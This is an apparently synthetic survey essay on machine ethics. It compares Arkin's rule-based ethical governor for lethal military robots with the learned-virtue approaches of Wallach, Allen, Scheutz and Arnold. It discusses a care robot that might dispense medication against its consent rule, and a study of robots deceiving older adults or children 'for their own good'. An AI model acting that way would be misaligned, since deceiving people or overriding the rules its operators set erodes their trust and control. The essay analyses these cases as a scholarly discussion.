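# Rules or Virtues for Robots: Arkin, Wallach and Allen, and Scheutz and Arnold on Machine Ethics

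## What the disagreement is about

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computers and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent, a phrase that Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, traces to a 2000 paper. Since then, researchers have debated whether engineers should write a robot's ethics in advance, as rules, or whether the robot should learn at least part of it from experience, roughly as people acquire good character.

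In *Feats without Heroes* (2016), Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold of Tufts University describe a case in which a care-home robot is looking after a resident who is writhing in pain and asks for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot has clear instructions not to dispense medication without a physician's direct consent. The physician has left for a family emergency and will be back in two hours. She has told the robot that an early dose would not hurt the patient, but she has not authorised one.

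A robot that follows its rule refuses to give the painkiller, and the resident waits. A robot that calculates consequences weighs two hours of agony against a medical risk that the physician thinks negligible, possible legal trouble for the home, and the loss of staff trust in letting the robot use the cabinet. It would probably give the painkiller, though that depends on numbers somebody has to supply. A robot with a trained disposition responds as it has learned to in similar cases, where people rewarded the responses they would want from a good nurse. It might keep the resident company, keep ringing the physician and fetch the nurse on duty, or it might hand over the pill. Its builders could not be certain beforehand what it would do, and it might be unable to give them a reason afterwards.

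### Three families of ethical theory

Each of these robots corresponds to a theory in moral philosophy. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 machines with some ethics built in, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) introduce the theories with an example in which teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman helps him. Her action is right under all the theories, but for different reasons. In harder cases, such as the painkiller, that difference can change the verdict.

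Deontology is the family of theories that judge acts by duties, permissions and prohibitions. On this view, the woman did right because there is a duty to help people in distress. In Immanuel Kant's version, the best known, people must act only on intentions that they could will everyone to act on, and must never treat a person merely as a means. A good result does not make up for a bad intention. If John means to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake, a Kantian still thinks he acted wrongly, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out. Some duties are absolute, while others, called prima facie duties, hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, match this to a distinction programmers already use, between hard constraints that a system must never violate and soft ones that it may stretch. In the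 care home, a rule-following robot could give the painkiller after all if the consent rule is soft.

Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. Its main form, utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so the woman did right because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act, while rule utilitarians follow the rules that would produce the most well-being. A rule-utilitarian robot could run the same code as a deontologist's robot, with only the justification differing. Almost all the consequentialist machines in the survey use act utilitarianism, so their builders have to put a number on well-being. One candidate is quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics, but a different measure can yield a different answer.

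Virtue ethics starts from good character and the judgement that goes with it. On this view, the woman did right because she showed benevolence and courage. Virtue ethicists draw on Aristotle, who held that people become virtuous through experience and good habits, much as they learn a craft. Which traits count as virtues also depends on the role. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, borrow the example that good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. Few builders have tried to implement this theory in a machine. Tolmeijer and colleagues say this is partly because it is unclear whether a machine has a character at all, and partly because nobody can establish that an agent is virtuous from its actions alone, since the reasons behind them matter too.

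### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A second set of terms describes how engineers get moral behaviour into a machine. It comes largely from Allen, Smit and Wallach's 2005 paper *Artificial Morality*. In a top-down approach, engineers design the machine to carry out a stated ethical theory or set of rules. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its moral behaviour through learning, feedback or simulated evolution. In simulated evolution, a computer runs a population of programs, keeps the ones that score best on some measure, recombines them and repeats the process. Lin and colleagues observe that somebody has to define "most moral" before the computer can score anything. In a hybrid approach, stated principles and learned behaviour both shape what the machine does.

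The choice between rules and learning hardly matters for many machines, because their designers can foresee every option the machines will meet and program a suitable response to each. Wallach calls this "operational morality". A machine that works in settings its designers did not foresee has to weigh moral considerations for itself, which he calls "functional morality". The disagreement is about machines of this second kind.

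"Top-down" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In engineering, it means breaking a task into smaller tasks, building a module for each and assembling the modules. The care robot's designers might split its job into recognising a request, reading the chart, reaching the physician and opening the cabinet, without using any moral theory. In ethics, it means deriving the verdict on a particular act from a general principle. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen combine the two. Lin and colleagues, who credit them, describe a top-down design as one that takes a specified ethical theory, analyses what computing it would require, and uses that analysis to guide the choice of algorithms and subsystems. A utilitarian care robot would be top-down in this combined sense. Because the theory calls for the best outcome, the engineers would build one module to predict outcomes, another to score them and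 a third to compare the scores.

Tolmeijer and colleagues rightly keep ethical theory and design approach on separate axes, because deontology and virtue ethics can each be built top-down or bottom-up. A machine can learn a duty. Allen, Wallach and Smit list an early project that built a learning model for informed consent in medicine around prima facie duties. Programmers can also write out a list of virtues, with the situations that call for each, and have the robot check its options against the list without learning anything. Lin and colleagues come close to this. They recommend a virtuous robot, but add that a military robot's virtue will for now probably consist in steadfastly obeying programmed laws of war and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). Although this is virtue ethics in name, the resulting program might be hard to tell from a deontologist's.

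Learning is not specific to virtue ethics, either. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes an agent's behaviour and infers what the agent values, expressed as a numerical reward. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) class this technique as bottom-up, but a machine that then maximises the reward is much closer to consequentialism than to Aristotle's virtue ethics.

### Writing duties in logic

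Logicians have a compact notation for duties. Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic: O for what is obligatory, P for what is permitted and F for what is forbidden. Any one of them suffices to define the other two. Let p stand for an act and ¬ for "not", and take O as given:

- P p = ¬O¬p. An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it.
- F p = O¬p. An act is forbidden when there is an obligation to refrain from it.

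It follows that F p is the same as ¬P p, so "forbidden" and "not permitted" mean the same thing, as they should. If we start from P instead, O p = ¬P¬p, so an act is obligatory when omitting it is not permitted.

Let d stand for "the robot dispenses the painkiller". Until the physician consents, d is forbidden (F d). Her consent makes d permitted (P d) but does not by itself make it obligatory (O d), so a robot that still left the bottle on the shelf would break no rule so far stated. Suppose the home also obliges the robot to relieve severe pain, and the painkiller is the only means. Before the physician consents, the robot is then obliged both to dispense it (O d) and not to dispense it (O¬d). Standard deontic logic treats that pair as a contradiction but does not determine which duty takes priority, so the designer must rank the two duties or attach a condition to one of them.

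Not every rule-based robot uses these operators. The roboticist Ronald Arkin told Weng in an interview that much of his work is based on first-order predicate logic, the ordinary logic of objects and their properties. He said Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had already applied deontic logic in this area.

### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

In a 2009 article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. The weakest, the ethical impact agent, only has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples include cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and aircraft with devices that warn the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes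 ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters most here. If the care home fits its medicine cabinet with a lock that opens only with a physician's code, the lock is an implicit agent because it enforces the consent rule without representing it. A robot that stores the rule, recognizes when it applies and weighs it against the resident's pain is an explicit agent. Moor thought robot ethics should aim for explicit agents because they are interesting enough to be worth building and, unlike full agents, do not require settling whether a machine can be conscious. Allen, Wallach and Smit similarly ask only for machines that act as if they were moral agents.

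Moor allowed that an explicit agent might get its ethics from neural network training or simulated evolution rather than from a programmer. But he also described the explicit agent as having general principles that it adjusts to fit the situation, so a network with good habits but no principles it could state is hard to place on his scale. Much of the later argument over virtue is about such machines.

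### The three parties

Allen came to machine ethics from the philosophy of science and of mind, and had worked mostly on animal cognition. "I am not an ethicist!" he told an interviewer in Allen (2010), recalling that his first question was the technical one of whether a computer could compute Kant's theory or Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The idea of computing an ethical theory became the top-down approach in his work with Wallach, who was at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. With Iva Smit, a consultant trained in organisational and health psychology, they wrote a paper on top-down and bottom-up design for the machine ethics symposium of AAAI (2005), a learned society for artificial intelligence. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out around the start of 2009.

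Arkin, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, came from robot engineering. According to Communications of the ACM, his 2006 proposal to the US Army Research Office brought him $300,000 for three years of work: one year to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots, one to design a system, and one to build and test a prototype. His aim in Arkin (2008), *Governing lethal behavior*, was to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The summary of the technical report behind that paper, reproduced in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes these first steps as "very preliminary". Arkin also set out to show that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers currently do.

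Scheutz, a computer scientist, and Arnold, who works on ethics in Scheutz's laboratory, joined the debate later. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research gave Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer a grant to study moral competence in robots (Stacey 2014), and Scheutz and Arnold published their paper on the care robot in 2016.

The three parties never met in a single exchange, so the debate has to be reconstructed from separate works, most of them from 2005 to 2022 and often written in response to somebody else. They rarely address each other directly. *Moral Machines* does discuss Arkin's report. In a passage quoted in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Wallach and Allen write that his architecture "owes little to what is known of human cognitive architecture", which they call a perfectly good way to get an engineering job done, though not their way. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*,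 a volume of interviews edited by Dabringer, includes Allen and Arkin in separate chapters.

Arkin holds that a military robot should carry the laws of war as explicit constraints. A component he calls the ethical governor would check each proposed lethal action against them before the robot could act. Wallach and Allen hold that no set of rules is adequate alone. They look to virtue as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches because, according to the abstract of their chapter *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), people can describe the virtues explicitly but seem to acquire them bottom-up. Scheutz and Arnold want explicit norms that a robot can learn and can cite when it explains its actions. They share Wallach and Allen's interest in learning but do not defend virtue ethics. They think the goal is the best action and that talking about the robot's own virtues is a mistake.

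These writers disagree partly because they have different robots in mind. The Notre Dame reviewer notes that Arkin can avoid the disputes among general ethical theories because nations have already agreed on rules of war. Wallach and Allen wanted something much more general, modelled on human thought and emotion. Scheutz and Arnold's robots work in homes, hospitals and subway stations, where many norms apply but no treaty sets them out.

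## The case for rules written in logic

The most general argument for writing a robot's ethics in logic came from Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer, whose work Arkin cites. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that a robot should act only when a computer can prove the action permissible under an ethical code chosen by humans. They don't favor a particular code. A hospital might choose utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and deontological rules for mercy killing, and the method would handle both because both would be written as logical formulas.

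Engineers first translate the code from English into a formal logic. To this they add general truths about the world (if one moment is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third) and facts about the robot's workplace, such as the floor plan of the hospital. Call the whole collection Γ. Logicians write Γ ⊢ p when p follows from Γ by the logic's rules of inference. With P standing for "permitted", as before, the requirement on any action a is:

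do a only if Γ ⊢ P a

The robot must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, apart from cases where obligations tie or conflict.

Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend any action if the software cannot settle whether it is permissible. Human overseers then work out the answer with the help of interactive theorem-proving software. A robot that was allowed to do anything its code did not forbid would instead act in every case its programmers forgot. The care robot of the previous section could not derive P d, permission to dispense the painkiller, before the physician consented, so it would keep the cabinet shut and call for a human. The resident would go without the painkiller at least until somebody answered.

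### Two robots in intensive care

The group illustrates the method with an imagined intensive care unit in the year 2020, where two robots work the night shift. R1 looks after a patient on life support whom the staff expect to wean off it as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition whose extreme pain requires a very expensive drug. Each robot could do one bad thing. R1could switch off the life support without authorisation, so that the patient's organs could go to five people who will otherwise die waiting for a transplant. R2 could delay the painkiller to save money for the hospital, which is short of funds.

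Standard deontic logic is awkward here, because its operator O attaches to states of affairs. "It ought to be that the patient gets the drug" leaves open whose job it is to bring it. The group therefore used a logic devised by the philosopher John Horty, which has one operator for "agent α sees to it that p" and another for "agent α ought to see to it that p". They then wrote four candidate codes, two harshly utilitarian (J and J*) and two closer to common sense (O and O*, which have nothing to do with the operator O):

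| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 switches off the life support | No |
| J* | As J, and R2 delays the painkiller | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the painkiller | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 keeps the life support on | Yes |

Each robot either does its bad thing or refrains, so there are four possible outcomes. The paper's ranking of these, made by hand, runs from the best (both patients get proper care) to the worst (one dies and the other lies in pain). The ranks are marked with plus and minus signs, because numbers might suggest that utility was being added up. The software then checks whether the best outcome follows from each code, and only O* passes. O* obliges R1 to keep the life support running and, because it includes O, obliges R2 to bring the drug on time. The paper assumes that robots always meet sufficiently strict obligations, so both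 robots do what O* requires, which gives the best outcome.

Code O is the most instructive failure. It contains nothing wicked, but it leaves R1 out, so nobody can prove what R1 will do. Testers who watched R1 behave well for a month could easily miss the gap, whereas the failed proof exposes it before anyone deploys the robot. But a proof cannot settle the ethics, because it depends on a ranking of outcomes chosen in advance, which here put keeping the first patient alive above saving the five on the waiting list. A hospital that ranked the outcomes the other way round could run the same software and get a proof in favour of J*.

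### Proof, explanation and repair

People can come to trust software by testing it on many cases or by proving that it will behave as intended. Software that passes many tests can still fail the next one, which is why Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof for robots that have the power to end a life. A proof covers every case its premises describe, but no others. If the formulas record a bottle as painkiller and somebody has filled it with something else, the proof is still valid even though one of its premises is false.

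A proof can also serve as an explanation if people can read it. Many automated theorem provers use resolution, whose output is almost unreadable to non-specialists. The Rensselaer group instead chose natural deduction, in which the program makes a supposition, works out what follows and then discharges the supposition, much as a mathematician would. They expected to turn the results into ordinary English for the overseers. They also note that ethicists already state principles and reason from them, and never try to reduce "forbidden" to a pattern of numbers. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin similarly said that neural networks may give good results but cannot provide a human with an explanation of a decision afterwards.

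The remaining advantage is that engineers can repair one rule at a time. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, quote the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who worried that nobody can fairly hold an operator responsible for a machine whose learning makes it unpredictable. Matthias allowed that when a machine stores its facts and rules as symbols, "we can always check the stored information" and correct it if necessary. If the care home decides to accept a physician's consent by telephone, an engineer can rewrite the consent rule and leave the others unchanged, whereas a trained network has no obvious single place to make that change. The engineer should still rerun the proofs, because changing one rule can alter what follows from the rest.

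Bringsjord and colleagues were frank about what might go wrong. Their hardest problem is a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let s stand for "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it". All of the following could easily be true in a real hospital:

1. O s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient so.
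3. ¬s → O¬t. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. He does not perform it.

Standard deontic logic lets us infer O s → O t from line 2. With line 1, that gives O t, so Jones ought to tell the patient. Lines 3 and 4 give O¬t, so he ought not to. This is the same kind of contradiction as in the painkiller case, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including permission for whatever the robot was about to do. Even robots that never fail in their duties will face such situations, because the people they work with will fail in theirs. Logicians have built deontic logics that can handle duties arising from somebody else's breach, and in 2006 the group was still trying to adapt and mechanise them.

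They also conceded that proofs in logics this expressive take time, and that the method is useless where humans cannot state a code. They advised keeping robots out of life-or-death work in such cases.

### Why Arkin chose war

For Arkin, the battlefield had an advantage over the hospital as a starting point for machine ethics, because states have already written the rules. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, people who have surrendered, hospitals and cultural property, and the rules of engagement for a mission specify which targets and areas are allowed. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the project page of the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience".

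The other half of his case concerns the soldiers such robots would join or replace. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of combat, even after training. His main evidence is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say yes. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

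Arkin argues that a robot need not have anger or fear and need not protect itself. When it cannot tell whether someone is a combatant, it can hold its fire and risk destruction, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this tendency, which robots need not share, may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots eventually to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources faster. In a team of soldiers and robots, a robot could also report violations by anyone on its side, and its presence alone might discourage them.

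The point about self-preservation is the strongest of these because it depends on a design choice that engineers can make now. The points about perception depend on equipment that did not exist when Arkin wrote. Emotion explains only part of what goes wrong in war. Arkin's own list of reasons why troops commit war crimes also includes outside pressure to produce a high body count and unclear orders, which a robot without emotions would still receive.

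Some military ethicists hold that soldiers who kill from a safe distance, such as drone pilots, should rely mainly on clear rules, because they have little use for courage and can deliberate more calmly than soldiers under fire. A robot with no fear of being destroyed would be the extreme case. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, reject this view and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that virtues still matter. They argue that rules need interpretation before anyone can apply them, and that somebody has to notice when an exception is due. If they are right, a robot would still need good judgement even without fear, which is only one cause of bad judgement.

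Arkin told the New York Times that his claim that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers is a "research hypothesis", in a remark reprinted by the publisher of his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He says he is convinced of the claim, though he does not expect a perfectly ethical robot. The Surgeon General's report supports only the premise that soldiers fall short. To test whether robots would do better, researchers would have to put robots and soldiers in comparable situations and count the violations.

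Arkin's laboratory tested only whether a program applies its constraints correctly once it has a correct description of the scene. It built a prototype and ran it in MissionLab, its own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The group assumed that robots would one day be able to tell combatants from civilians, but acknowledged that robots could not yet do this in most situations. Arkin told Weng that the work ended around 2010 and that the prototype was never meant for use in the field.

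Arkin's survey evidence also comes from a different kind of war than the one in which he would use the robots. The survey comes from Iraq, where troops faced insurgents who were hard to tell from civilians. Arkin told Weng that such robots should be used only for narrow tasks in high-intensity war between states, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and kept out of modern counter-insurgency.

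### How the ethical governor works

The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. In a robot, it sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it "a bolt-on component", and in principle engineers could attach it to a robot whose other software has no ethics.

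First, a module converts the sensors' reports, each of which has a degree of certainty, into logical assertions such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area in which the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". The module posts these assertions on a shared list, which it rebuilds every time the robot proposes to use force. Before the mission, people set the level of certainty required for each kind of target. If the robot's certainty is below that level, the governor refuses permission, and the robot can try to get a better look.

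The governor then fetches the active constraints. Those from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, because they rarely change, and those from the rules of engagement sit in short-term memory, because they change with each mission. Every constraint has the same seven fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from, such as the laws of war |
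| Active | Whether the rule applies to this mission |
| Brief description | A short label for human readers |
| Full description | The law or rule of engagement in words |
| Classification | A category that fixes the order in which the governor handles constraints |
| Logical form | The condition that makes the constraint true |

One prohibition protects cultural property. Its full description mentions buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. Its logical form has two parts, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which mean that the robot has identified its target and that the target is close to a cultural landmark. The robot uses such descriptions only to give its operator a reason when it refuses to fire, not to make the decision.

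The governor checks the prohibitions first, and none of them may be true. It goes on to the obligations, at least one of which must be true. If the proposed attack passes both checks, the governor works out whether a proportionate way of carrying it out exists. Let f₁ to fₘ be the active prohibitions and o₁ to oₙ the active obligations. Let t stand for the preliminary conditions (the mission is authorised, there is military necessity, somebody has accepted responsibility, and the robot has identified the target with enough certainty), and let q stand for "a proportionate attack exists". The whole test is then:

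fire only if t ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ q

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The third part is unusual because it requires more than permission. The robot in the care home could act on the physician's permission alone, but Arkin and colleagues also require an explicit order to attack a certain kind of target before a robot kills. The order makes it easier to establish afterwards who was responsible for the attack.

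If the mission planners forget to write an obligation, the third part of the formula is false and the robot does not fire. But if they forget a prohibition, nothing in the formula replaces it. The same thing happens when the sensors miss a hospital. No assertion about a hospital reaches the list, so the prohibition is not evaluated as true and the governor lets the attack proceed to the next check. Bringsjord and colleagues' demand for a proof of permissibility was meant to guard against gaps in a code, but the governor gives that protection only when the gap is a missing obligation.

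### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that patrolled two kill zones. They set the rest of the software to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They are legitimate targets, and the cemetery is inside a kill zone, where attacks are permitted. The software proposes an attack, but the governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which triggers the prohibition on attacking near cultural property. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible. The group modelled the case loosely on an event that the Associated Press reported in September 2006, when the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor's decision therefore matches the one human commanders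 made. This is a reasonable check that the governor works, but it gives no evidence that a robot would show more restraint than people do.

The second scenario is harder. The drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition is true of the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is, so the decision comes down to proportionality. The governor searches through the ways in which the drone could carry out the attack. It discards any that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings that would result from the others, and looks for the least harmful. It then compares the expected harm with a table that sets how much is acceptable for a target of a given importance:

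| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The values are hypothetical, and a human assigns the level of necessity, which is 2 for this mission. The governor rules out attacks that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects it, and attacks that would damage the flats, because the harm would be too great for a target at level 2. It finds and permits an attack that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

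The rules forbid the drone to hit the hospital at any level of military necessity, but they protect the flats only because the convoy's military necessity is low. If it were at level 5, the table would permit high collateral damage, and the rules could allow an attack that destroyed the flats unless some other constraint protected them.

This is why the system is less purely deontological than its reputation suggests. Arkin and colleagues say that it takes a deontological perspective from the laws of war and a utilitarian one for proportionality, and that it minimises collateral damage "in a utilitarian manner". They connect the two through just war theory, in which the principle of double effect excuses the foreseen deaths of innocent people if the attacker does not intend them and they are not out of proportion to the military gain. The philosopher Michael Walzer added that the attacker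 must try to reduce those deaths, a requirement that Arkin calls the principle of double intention. Arkin tries to program this requirement as a search for the least harmful attack, so the rule-based robot must also predict consequences and do all the computation that this involves.

The governor's logic is also simpler than its reputation suggests. The prototype's constraints used only propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", although Arkin describes the work as resting on first-order predicate logic and a diagram of the design labels the component that applies constraints "Deontic Logic". Each constraint has a type field that records whether it forbids or obliges, and the program handles the two types differently. That is probably enough for rules this explicit, but the governor cannot reason about its duties as Bringsjord's robots were supposed to.

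### Guilt and responsibility

The governor relies on predictions that can be wrong, so Arkin and colleagues added a second component, the ethical adaptor, to change the robot's behaviour after a bad result. The adaptor keeps a running total that they call guilt, though they stress that the word names a variable and that the robot feels nothing. They chose an emotion deliberately, and cite Allen, Wallach and Smit for the view that a truly ethical machine may need emotions at some level.

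After each attack the robot estimates the damage and compares it with what the governor had predicted. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the guilt variable rises. It can also rise when an operator criticises what the robot did. The group adapted the calculation from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. With the terms for criticism and for the robot's own threshold left out, as they are in the published example, it is:

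guilt added = a × (σ₁b₁ + σ₂b₂ + σ₃b₃ + σ₄b₄)

Here b₁ is the number of casualties on the robot's own side and b₂ the number of civilian casualties. The terms b₃ and b₄ measure how far civilian casualties and damage to buildings exceeded what the target's importance allowed. The values given for the weights and for the factor a are arbitrary placeholders. The weights σ₁ to σ₄ are infinity, 1, 50 and 25. The factor a falls from 1 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important, so a robot on a vital mission accumulates guilt more slowly.

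In the example, a drone on a mission of medium importance (a = 0.75) attacks in the belief that it will harm no civilians. Two die, and a nearby building is badly damaged. The governor had underestimated each kind of harm by one step, so the sum is:

0.75 × (0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

That is enough to disable the drone's most destructive class of weapon. When a second attack also kills more civilians than predicted, guilt reaches its maximum of 100 and the drone loses the use of all its weapons, though it can still do reconnaissance. Guilt can only go up during a mission, and the weapons stay disabled until a review after the mission or an operator overrides the adaptor.

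The two deaths account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points, while the failure to keep them within the allowed limit accounts for 37.5. With the same weights, a drone that killed two civilians but stayed within the limit would add 1.5 points and carry on, whereas a single death on its own side would disarm it at once. This variable makes sense as a way to disarm a robot whose estimates have proved unreliable, but it is far from what most people mean by guilt.

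The robot also learns little from the experience. The designers intended the review to produce new prohibitions for later missions, but had not built that part. Arkin told Weng that the group had deliberately kept machine learning out of the military system, for fear that a robot might start to generalise about whom to target. Compassion was also missing. Arkin and colleagues replied that the laws of war already contain much of it in their protection of civilians and the wounded, so a robot that followed them strictly would be showing compassion, though a virtue ethicist would probably call this obedience.

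A third component, the responsibility advisor, deals with the people who send the robot out. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical, because somebody must be answerable for a war crime and it would be unjust to blame the commander for what the machine chose to do. The 2009 paper on responsibility replies that designers can make it explicit beforehand who is responsible. The advisor checks the operator's identity and date of training and offers a list of missions that a commander has approved. It then displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with relevant cases from the news, and the operator has to accept the obligations one at a time. After that, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

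The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can stop an attack at once from the console. To permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must authorise it separately, after the system has shown them which constraints the attack would violate. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

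In their modest published test of the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and set up two missions, one based on the cemetery and one on video of an American helicopter crew who were told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant duties in both cases. Experiments then under way were to test whether operators who use the advisor follow the laws of war better than those who do not. This matters because people who have to tick a long series of boxes may stop reading them.

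### From war to care and play

Arkin always meant the design to work outside war, and his next governor was for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen the facial muscles, so that patients look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers misread them, and the relationship suffers. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, designed a robot that monitors conversations between patients and caregivers and steps in when someone's dignity is at risk.

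The military governor only had to allow or block an attack. A mediator needs a range of responses, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each linked to its own intervention. They drew six rules from clinical manuals. Four are prohibitions against yelling, foul language, interrupting and prolonged silence, and two are obligations to stay in the room until the session ends and to keep everyone safe. Each rule needs a condition that sensors can detect. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness over the first few minutes, and the rule fires if the patient's voice stays above that average by a set margin for a set time.

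Treaties could not supply rules for this setting, and the manuals used instead provide less guidance. Five of the six rules cover only the patient's behavior, although a caregiver can damage a patient's dignity at least as easily. The planned adaptor would partly correct this by looking for moments when the patient feels shame or embarrassment and the caregiver shows too little empathy. Arkin and colleagues had called deontic logic an excellent choice for robots outside war, where the reasoning goes beyond enforcing existing laws. But the mediator, like the drone, labels its rules as prohibitions and obligations, and otherwise works by simple if-then matching.

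According to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the group later put the system on a humanoid robot, filmed it intervening in staged situations, and interviewed people aged 60 or over about whether its responses were appropriate. This went further than the military work because people outside the laboratory judged the robot's behaviour, though they judged it on video. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that tests with patients were still to come.

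This project also brought Arkin and Scheutz together. Shim and Arkin (2017), a book chapter with the same title, names Scheutz among the collaborators on the grant. Scheutz was also connected to Bringsjord's group. RPI's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* reports that he led the Navy's project on moral competence in robots, and that its programme officer was Paul Bello, who co-wrote the 2006 proposal.

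In his later work Arkin moved further from a fixed code. He had already argued that a robot might sometimes have to deceive people for their own good, for instance to get a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept treatment. No treaty or manual has a rule for when that is acceptable, so he and his colleagues asked people. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 100 ordinary adults and 22 ethics experts. Participants judged whether it would be acceptable to deceive an older adult who becomes frustrated by mistakes while learning to sort pills, or a child who is losing at the board game Connect Four, for example by letting the child win. The ordinary adults gave their own opinion, while the experts answered separately for each of several theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics.

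When the older adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the answers for the two situations differed significantly under only one theory, the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and the needs of particular people. When the older adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row, the ordinary adults were significantly less willing to accept deception over the pills than in the game. The experts were too, under every theory except social justice theory. This is encouraging for designers, because a robot could sometimes act before anyone settles which theory is true. But there were only 22 experts, and the analysis left out their "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the total for the pills and 38% for the game. Where a theory showed no significant difference, there may have been too few answers to detect one.

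The surveys are groundwork for an architecture that would switch between ethical theories according to the situation. The 2022 paper presents this architecture as an aim but does not describe it. Chen and colleagues want it because, they write, robots that follow predefined ethical rules may not behave appropriately in realistic situations that nobody foresaw. They cite Arkin's own paper on the ethical adaptor as an example of the rule-based approach.

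## Wallach and Allen: virtue as stated principle and learned habit

Arkin could start from the laws of war, but Wallach and Allen wanted machines to take moral considerations into account where no such code exists. They also considered systems other than robots. One of their examples in *Moral Machines* is the US blackout of 2003, when control software at power plants began shutdown procedures so fast that people had almost no time to intervene. Allen says in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that most machines whose decisions cause harm cannot take that harm into account. He and Wallach asked how engineers could improve these machines.

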